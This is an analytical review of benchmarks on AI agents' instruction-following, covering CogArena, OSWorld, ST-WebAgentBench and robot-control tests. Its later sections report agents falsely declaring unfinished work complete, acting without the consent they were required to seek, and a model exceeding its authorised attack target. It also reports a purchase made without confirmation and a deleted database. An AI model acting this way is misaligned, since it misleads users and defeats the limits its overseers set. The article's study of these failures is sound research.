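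That zero may partly reflect the agents' speed. They took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, so if the first 50 pictures changed automatically every 2.5 seconds, an agent could have missed many of them between screenshots. In that case, an agent that pressed "old" or "new" afterwards would have been following the instruction as well as it still could.

### The same task ten times

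Each model did every task in ten sessions, with newly generated pictures or choices each time. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the pattern score was zero in some sessions and above zero in others. The median standard deviation of the score across sessions of the same combination was 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the marbles task, participants choose between a sure five points and a gamble, and people gamble more often when the expected payoff is higher. Kimi clearly did the same in five of the eight sessions that could test this. By the pass^*k* formula, two sessions picked at random from those eight would both show the pattern 36% of the time. A researcher who ran the task once could have concluded either that Kimi weighs payoffs sensibly or that it ignores them, depending on the session.

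Part of this variation comes from the test, because the choices change between sessions and a result just short of statistical significance gets half the credit of one just past it. The models' ranking varied less than their individual results. When the researchers resampled the ten repeats 2,000 times, Gemini 3 Flash came first every time.

Fernandez and colleagues also ran a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once on each task. It passed every check on nine tasks and scored 0.6 on the tenth, the recall of word pairs, for an average completion score of 0.960. With only ten sessions, the 95% Wilson interval for its full-completion rate is about 60% to 98%. Gemini 3 Flash, a much cheaper model, had a completion score of 0.936, so GPT-5.6 Sol's result does not prove that greater ability prevents early stopping.

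GPT-5.6 Sol's pattern score averaged 0.656, compared with 0.490 for the four cheaper models in their measurable sessions. But it beat the best of them on only four of the ten tasks. Its largest gain was in picture memory, where it showed all the expected patterns. This shows that models using Browser-Use don't inevitably miss pictures, although one session doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would do this well.

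### When a missing human pattern is a failure

An agent can do everything an experiment requires without showing every pattern found in human behavior. Fernandez and colleagues therefore sort the patterns into 33 capacities, which a good strategy for the task would also produce, and six biases, which a good strategy would not necessarily produce.

One example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain in a single round by defecting. The agent plays 15 rounds against a program that always copies the agent's previous move. The highest-scoring plan is to cooperate in every round except the last. Cooperating after the program has cooperated is part of this plan, so that pattern is a capacity. People also tend to answer a defection with a defection, which is a bias because retaliating loses points against this opponent.

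The game shows a third reason a pattern can be missing from the data. If the agent cooperates every time, the program never defects, so we can't tell how the agent would have responded to a defection. Only one of the 40 sessions could test for retaliation. The scoring leaves out patterns that a session could not test, because counting them as zero would penalise an agent for playing well.

In the measurable sessions, agents showed 66% of the testable biases but only 31% of the testable capacities, so the pattern score of 0.490 overstates how well they did the tasks. Seven of the capacities concern response times, such as speeding up with practice, which matter little to someone who only wants the task done correctly. Without these, agents showed 36% of the capacities. Agents reproduced some moral preferences especially often, choosing to save the larger group in the driverless-car dilemmas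 in all 20 sessions where this could be tested.

Agents were clearly unable to do the foraging task well. The agent presses F to keep picking apples from a patch that yields less each time, or J to travel to a fresh one. To collect the most apples, it should leave when the patch's yield falls below the average, and stay longer when travel takes more time. Agents pressed F on 96% of decisions, and they earned less than random key presses, which led to new patches more often. Completion scores don't reflect this problem because the agents gave valid responses throughout. Whether they disregarded an instruction or chose a bad strategy depends on what goal the instruction screen gave them.

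### Human scores, deadlines and moving dots

No scored human sample has yet taken CogArena's own versions of the experiments. The researchers computed 24 of the 31 human accuracy baselines from the original studies' data and derived or set the rest themselves. An agent with an accuracy score of 0.5 has therefore matched people who did a similar task, sometimes with different materials. For instance, the baseline for the picture-memory task comes from a study that used photographs, while CogArena uses generated patterns. Fernandez and colleagues think the patterns are probably easier to tell apart, which would inflate the agents' scores.

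The deadlines were turned off, so a slow reply could not count as a missed trial. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can follow the instructions at all, but the results provide little evidence about how agents would perform under time limits. On the moving-dots task, the agents' median response time was about 12 times as long as people's.

In the moving-dots task, each trial shows 200 dots for two seconds, and some drift left or right while the others move at random. A single screenshot contains no movement, so Fernandez and colleagues caution against reading much into the scores. People respond faster when more dots move together, but none of the 21 testable sessions showed this pattern.

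Yet Gemini 3 Flash judged the direction better than chance in nine of its ten sessions, while the random program did so in two. GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores imply an accuracy score of about 0.91 on this task, well above the average participant's. These models must have received some information about the direction. They may have been given two screenshots of the same trial, or found the answer in the page's code. If they used the code, their success doesn't show that they can see motion, and GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect picture memory result would need checking for the same reason.

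All of the models used Browser-Use, so the results reflect both the model and that software. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks when only the connecting software changes. The similarity score, where higher means more similar, was 0.852 on one test but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of browser tasks, though the uncertainty there was wide (0.004 to 0.577).

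Browser-Use has since changed. Version 1.0 came out on 10 November, and its agent now works by writing Python code, according to *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026). Other software can also get further than CogArena's completion rates suggest. The letter *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* presents videos of bots, all created by prompting alone, performing three typical online experiments. Three demonstrations don't establish a success rate, but they show that such systems can perform browser experiments.

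### Why agents declare an unfinished task finished

Agents also stop early on other kinds of task. *GTA* (2026) found that agents stopped early in 40 of a sample of 100 failed web tasks. *OS-Marathon* (2026) describes an agent that entered two of five files into a form and then emailed the form. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handle long cases on behalf of patients. They clearly claimed in 717 final reports that the work was complete, but 32% of those reports came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

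Running out of time explains little of this. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that on AutoLab, a set of long tasks outside the browser, agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after a median of 32% of the allowed time. In 86.7% of those cases they claimed to have finished, and they mentioned time in only 3.4% of their final messages. They tended to stop just after submitting a piece of work, whether or not their results were still improving.

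*WebArena-Pro* (2026) notes that a short run is not always a failure, because some tasks need only a few steps. CogArena avoids this ambiguity because the experiment has a fixed end and the page records whether the agent reached it. However, CogArena can't show why the agent stopped.

The agent may know that trials remain and stop anyway, which would be a clear failure of adherence. The *Agent Skill* includes an explicit instruction to proceed until the completion screen, and an agent that had read it and stopped at trial 40 of 100 would be breaking that instruction. However, Fernandez and colleagues do not state that the tested agents received the file. Without it, an agent would have had to infer the stopping point from the request and the screens.

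Alternatively, the agent may lose track of the page and mistake a blank screen or the end of a phase for the end of the experiment. The phishing sessions that lack most of the final phase fit this explanation, but the agent could also have chosen to quit early. Indirect evidence suggests that agents use screenshots to keep track of the page. When Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots and left only the page's text, the overall score on the phishing task fell by 49%, although the emails were still available as text.

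In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate doing a task from recognizing that it is done. They gave 20 models tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp, and required each model to finish by reporting the result. Two models left the home in the required state about equally often (40.4% and 39.9% of episodes), but one did so and reported the result correctly in 37.1% of episodes, and the other in only 17.4%. The model with the lower score often kept moving around after it had succeeded.

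Chen and colleagues also examined false reports of success from ten models. Between 65% and 88% of these reports came when the model had made no measurable progress. If the models had only misjudged the final step, they would more often have stopped close to the goal. But the researchers could not tell whether the models had badly misread the situation or were reporting success as a default way to end the task.

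The models then received feedback after each action on whether an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. The share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of correct completion rose by less than one point. It kept going longer and more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. Preventing an agent from stopping early may therefore only delay its failure.

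The connecting software could also be responsible, for example if it drops a keypress or if its own instructions encourage the model to finish quickly. It can't be the whole explanation in CogArena, because Gemini 3 Flash produced 96 measurable sessions and Qwen produced 41 with the same software. It may still work better with some models than others. Fernandez and colleagues had to exclude two further models because Browser-Use rejected the format of their commands. The random program's perfect completion record doesn't rule out a problem with Browser-Use, because that program controlled the page through different software.

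A counter on each screen, such as "trial 41 of 100", would help show why the agents stop early. If early stopping then became rare, the agents had probably been losing track of their progress. If they still stopped early, poor tracking would be a much less likely cause, and running the same models through other software would show how much of the remaining early stopping was due to Browser-Use.

In each case, the immediate problem for the user is that the agent reports an unfinished job as finished. The new version of Browser-Use has a partial safeguard. Zunic explains that after each run, it asks the same model to judge the run against the task, using the record of actions, the last few screenshots and the final page. This could catch an agent that stopped without looking, but a model that mistook a blank screen for the end might repeat the mistake when judging the run.

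## Following instructions at a computer screen and in a robot

In CogArena, the screens lead a participant from one step to the next. An agent used at work gets a typed request and has to work out the steps itself in ordinary software. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this. Its 369 tasks take place on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which runs real programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP.

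### One request, six actions

In one task, a two-layer picture is open in GIMP. The user wants the background layer filled with green, "leaving the object layer as is". This takes at least six actions, the median for OSWorld. One way is to click the background layer in the list of layers, click the current colour, type the code for green, confirm it, open the Edit menu and choose the fill command.

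The agent follows the usual loop of viewing screenshots and issuing commands, which it writes as code. It issues the command DONE when it considers the task finished. It can also issue FAIL, the right response to 30 tasks that ask for something the program can't do. A script then fetches the relevant part of the computer's final state, such as the edited file, and checks it.

An agent could wrongly turn the object green by taking "background" to mean the whole picture, clicking the wrong row in the list of layers, or choosing a colour without noticing that the object layer is still selected. The script treats these failures alike because it checks only the result. It would also pass an agent that painted over the object and then undid the mistake, which is appropriate for most office work.

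### Students who were new to the software

The human baseline comes from computer science college students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. That percentage corresponds to 267 of 369 tasks, so if each task had one attempt, the 95% Wilson interval is about 68% to 77%. The students' success rates were similar across software categories, ranging from 70.5% to 75.0%.

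The best model in 2024, GPT-4, completed 12.2% of the tasks, working from a text list of the elements on the screen. With screenshots alone, no model completed more than 5.8%.

Two years later, the leading models score higher than the students. R&D World (2026) collected figures from the laboratories' own reports in June: 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run, without the text list or a separate channel for running code. An agent system from Intelligence-Indeed leads the leaderboard at 90.2%.

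All of these scores are above the top of the students' range, but the models and the students took slightly different tests. The models took OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 version in which the OSWorld team repaired most of the instructions and scoring scripts. The human baseline still includes any failures caused by faulty scripts in 2024, while models tested now benefit from the repairs. The students were also novices, whereas someone who edits pictures every day wouldn't have to search for the list of layers.

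### What the OSWorld score measures

The research group Epoch AI audited the repaired version in 2025. One of the two auditors inspected every task, and the other reviewed a sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate they consider normal for tests of AI models.

Some errors make a task too hard. One task asks for hire cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th" without giving a time, but the script requires noon on both days. Other errors make a task too easy. When a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little, the script accepts any smaller size, including an unreadable 10%. In a third task, the stored answer to a calculation is wrong.

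If a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass, the students' 72.4% would mean that they completed about 80% of the rest. This correction is rough because the lenient scripts inflate scores.

The audit also found that much of OSWorld requires little use of the screen. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks by typing text commands in a terminal. For another 30%, it can replace much of the pointing and clicking with short programs. For instance, it can write a few lines of Python to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value above, instead of working in the spreadsheet as a person would. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets, although the set-up had not given it a tool for running code. Fable 5's run also lacked such a tool, but that doesn't guarantee that the model worked by sight.

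Even so, these shortcuts can't fully account for an 86% score. A model that completed every task in those two groups would score 45%, and would still need to complete about three-quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 86%. Those tasks do require it to find things on the screen and operate them.

Ambiguous instructions are a separate problem. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group, so "first" is also unclear. One auditor thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. The auditors found that this guess was often by far the hardest part of a task. An agent that guesses wrong has failed to do what the user meant, but that failure is unrelated to its ability to see the screen or carry out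 steps.

Most OSWorld tasks are also short. Only about 12% need more than 20 actions, so a high score says little about long instructions.

### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks, and Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person to complete one at roughly 1.6 hours. It scores each run at many checkpoints instead of once at the end, so each run has a partial score as well as a strict one.

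When the test came out in June, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, passed 54.8% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Agents had the most trouble when they had to work out something the screen didn't show, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to a requirement that changed mid-task. Several of these require memory as much as vision.

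Scores have risen since. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks that work without an internet connection. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard, Anthropic reported 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Simular, a company that helped create the test, reported 73.0% partial and 28.3% strict for its own agent.

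The two measures are only loosely connected. In the last two results, the partial scores differ by five points and the strict scores by 13, though the altered tasks may explain some of this. The 1.6 hours measures how long the tasks take people, not how many they complete, so these results can't be compared with a human score.

### Rules that the final result doesn't reveal

Suppose a user writes, "Remove the duplicate customers, but ask me before you delete anything." If an agent deletes exactly the right records without asking, a script that checks only the final customer list would pass the agent, even though it ignored part of the instruction.

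Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, check the rules separately. The 375 tasks use three web applications: a site for managing code, the back office of an online shop and a customer database. Each task has one or more rules, 3,057 in total. For example, the agent must ask before deleting a customer record and must not invent missing details. It must also keep new code projects private even if the user wants them public, because the organisation's rules outrank the user's. A task counts as completed under policy only if the agent finishes it and breaks no rule.

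Levy and colleagues tested three agents. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. In most violations, the agent failed to ask for consent or made additions or changes that nobody had requested. These figures are for the best of three attempts. Each agent completed between 2% and 5% of the tasks properly on all three.

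All three agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the published results include no newer one. The results are useful mainly for showing the effect of adding rules. The completion rate hardly changed as rules were added, but completion under policy fell from 18.2% with one rule to 7.1% with five or more. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways to handle several constraints at once.

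Compounding alone could produce much the same drop. When there was one rule, the agents followed it in about 75% of completed tasks (18.2 divided by 24.3). If they followed each of five rules independently at that rate, they would follow all five in about 24% of completed tasks, and completion under policy would be about 5.8%, slightly below the observed 7.1%. So each rule may be no harder to follow alongside others than alone, but an agent that breaks each rule a quarter of the time will still be unusable in an office with dozens of rules.

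The agents probably didn't fail because they forgot the rules, since the software repeated them with every new view of the page. But the scoring may make the consent problem look worse than it is. It compares the agent's question with a template, so an agent that asked permission in very different words could be counted as not having asked.

Newer models probably do much better. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well models followed rules on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which uses conversation and database commands instead of screens, and found markedly fewer violations among recent models. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a compliance score of 0.94, meaning it followed every rule in about 94% of tasks. The most common violation across models was a wrong charge or refund, which, unlike skipping a required question, is often a calculation error by an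 agent that was trying to comply.

### The same request, three times

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured consistency by running OSWorld tasks three times each. The first column of results shows the average success rate over the three runs, and the second shows the share of tasks solved on all three. The third column is the second divided by the first, which gives the chance that an agent that succeeds on one run also succeeds on the other two.

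| | Average success | Success on all three | Both other runs succeed after one success | Success on all three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% | 38.2% |

If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, Claude would have solved only 35% of tasks on all three runs (0.702 cubed). Most of its failures therefore occur on the same tasks each time, like those of System A in the example at the beginning. But after Claude completes a task once, a user should expect at least one failure in the next two attempts about 13% of the time.

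The gap between tasks an agent solves at least once and tasks it solves every time widens with more runs. Over ten runs, an agent with GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. So on roughly four tasks in ten, it could succeed but did not do so reliably.

Part of the inconsistency comes from instructions that leave a choice open. An agent may choose differently on each run, and only some of the choices pass. For the last column, the researchers rewrote each request to state what the scoring script would check. GPT-5 gained 12 points and Claude six. Kimi gained less than three, which could be chance. These gains are a best case, because few users could say in advance exactly what would count as success.

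Cosmetic changes to the computer also made Claude less reliable. Its rate of success on all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when two of the runs included such changes. Removing randomness from how models choose words made two small models more consistent but a third less so.

### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on the τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability rose only a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

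The same team maintains Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. In the update with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both models were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The comparison depends partly on the scale, which gives constant failure the same score as constant success. The weakest agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and the most accurate scores 0.85. A model that improves from very poor to mediocre can therefore score lower for consistency, even though it now completes tasks it never did before. Measuring how often a model succeeds on all *k* repeats would avoid this problem, because constant failure would score zero.

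GPT-5.5's published consistency score on τ-bench is 0.83. A task the model completes in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one it completes in three scores 0.04, so roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks must have had mixed results to produce that average. A company that tried each task once before handing it over to the model would have misjudged some of them.

The team also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could lower success, by amounts that varied considerably between models. Most models were less affected by broken software tools than by rewording. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench is mainly visual, so the trend may be different for agents that work from screenshots. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested models on computer-screen tasks, but compared them at only one point in time.

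### A language model in charge of a robot

On a computer, a model that knows which button to press can usually press it. A robot separates the two. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, put four general models in control of simulated robots in RoboColiseum, a test with four parts:

- **Instruction following** asks the robot to pick out an object by colour, size, number or another property, or to satisfy an either-or condition.
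- **Spatial reasoning** covers positions, ordering and stacking.
- **General manipulation** includes pouring, scooping, opening doors and holding a pot with both arms.
- **Robustness** repeats the instruction-following tasks with changes such as poor images, different lighting or a reworded request.

The connecting software, Agent2Act, works in a loop. The model receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a short history of what it has tried. It can also request the distance to a point, and receives a slightly inaccurate measurement, as from a real sensor. It then gives its next action, where the gripper should go and what it expects to see afterwards. The software checks that the arm can reach that position, turns the request into joint movements and returns new images. If the arm can't reach the position, the model receives the reason and tries again.

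| | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

All four models score 47 to 56 points higher on instruction following than on manipulation. The researchers ran Gemini at medium reasoning effort because its responses were slow, and the other models at high, which may put Gemini at a disadvantage.

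The scores are partial scores, averaged over the substeps of each task. In a separate comparison with one run of each of the ten instruction-following tasks, Astra completed nine. It failed to straighten an object, although its partial score on that task in the main test was 98%. Each model ran each case only once, so the results don't measure consistency.

Huang and colleagues report no human scores. The fairest comparison would be a person steering the same robot by remote control with the same camera images. The closest substitute is the paper's four models trained specifically to control robots. They score 63 to 66 on manipulation, well above the general models, so the tasks are feasible for the simulated robots. They score 82 to 90 on instruction following, below three of the four general models, which are better at working out which object the user means but worse at handling it.

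### Right object, wrong grip

All four models scored zero on stacking bowls and no higher than 20% on clearing a desk, which were among the hardest tasks. They failed to stack the bowls mainly because they kept missing their grasp on the rim until they ran out of steps. These results show a lack of ability rather than a failure to follow instructions, since a robot that repeatedly tries to grasp the correct bowl is attempting what the user asked.

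The result with the pot is less clear-cut. With the original instruction, Astra placed the grippers badly. When Huang and colleagues added guidance on how to grasp the pot, Astra took it by both handles and held it more steadily. So the robot was capable of a better grip, but the original instruction left out something a person would supply without thinking. The researchers attribute most of the manipulation failures to this kind of poor understanding of how objects can be handled.

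High scores on the instruction-following part also depend on the wording of the request and the quality of the images. Rewording the request lowered scores by 9 to 18 points. Astra fell from 99% to 86% on the same scenes, which is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs because its starting score was almost perfect. Poor images, with missing frames, noise or a partly covered lens, reduced Sol's score from 96% to 18% but Opus's only from 97% to 76%.

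Memory mattered too, at least in a very small test. Astra placed a block in a box in all four layouts when it had access to its earlier decisions, but in only two of the four when it didn't. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement. Four trials are too few to measure the effect, but the pattern fits an agent that has no record of what it has already tried.

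The instructions are simpler than those in iWISDM or Video-IFBench. Most only require the robot to choose one of several visible objects. The closest to a compound rule is an either-or request, on which the models scored between 93% and 100%. None of the ten tasks requires the robot to compare something it sees now with something that has disappeared, or to follow one of two procedures depending on the result.

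Astra also controlled a real two-armed robot. It picked up cups and blocks, chose blocks by colour and size, and stacked them. It folded a towel only after the researchers added a sensor that measures distance, and it never finished folding a garment that needed several folds. Observers judged the results by eye, and the paper gives no success rates for these trials. Astra was also slow, averaging 32.5 minutes per task on the ten instruction-following tasks in simulation.

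### Failures in use

Some deployed agents have failed to follow instructions that required no skill to obey, unlike a robot that drops a bowl because it is unable to do the job. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, though it worked with code rather than a screen.

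The Replit assistant could have left the database alone, so inability doesn't explain the deletion. It may have had the prohibition in view and acted against it, lost track of it, or not recognised that its command would delete the data. Only the first would be a departure from an instruction the assistant had understood, though the outcome is the same in all three. Duncan could ask people to state the rule afterwards. To distinguish these explanations in an agent, investigators need a record of its input and what it wrote before it acted.

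OpenAI describes a failure of the second kind in its report on GPT-6 Astra. Earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. For example, someone might ask for a hotel under £100, add that it should be near the station, and get a room near the station for £160.

The same report describes a cybersecurity test, prompted by an incident involving the software platform Hugging Face, in which the task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the limits after it couldn't reach the goal within them. If it had reached the goal that way, it would have received credit for completing the task under a scoring system that measured only completion.

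OpenAI measured how often models caused unintended harm or otherwise misbehaved when working at a computer screen, using tasks chosen to provoke such behavior. The rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Everyday rates should be lower because the tasks were deliberately difficult. OpenAI designed the test and ran its competitors' models itself, with generic software instead of the products that customers use.

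That last point also applies to OpenAI's own models. When OpenAI added its products' automatic review of actions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. With the review, Sol, the older model, was almost as safe on this test as Astra was without it.
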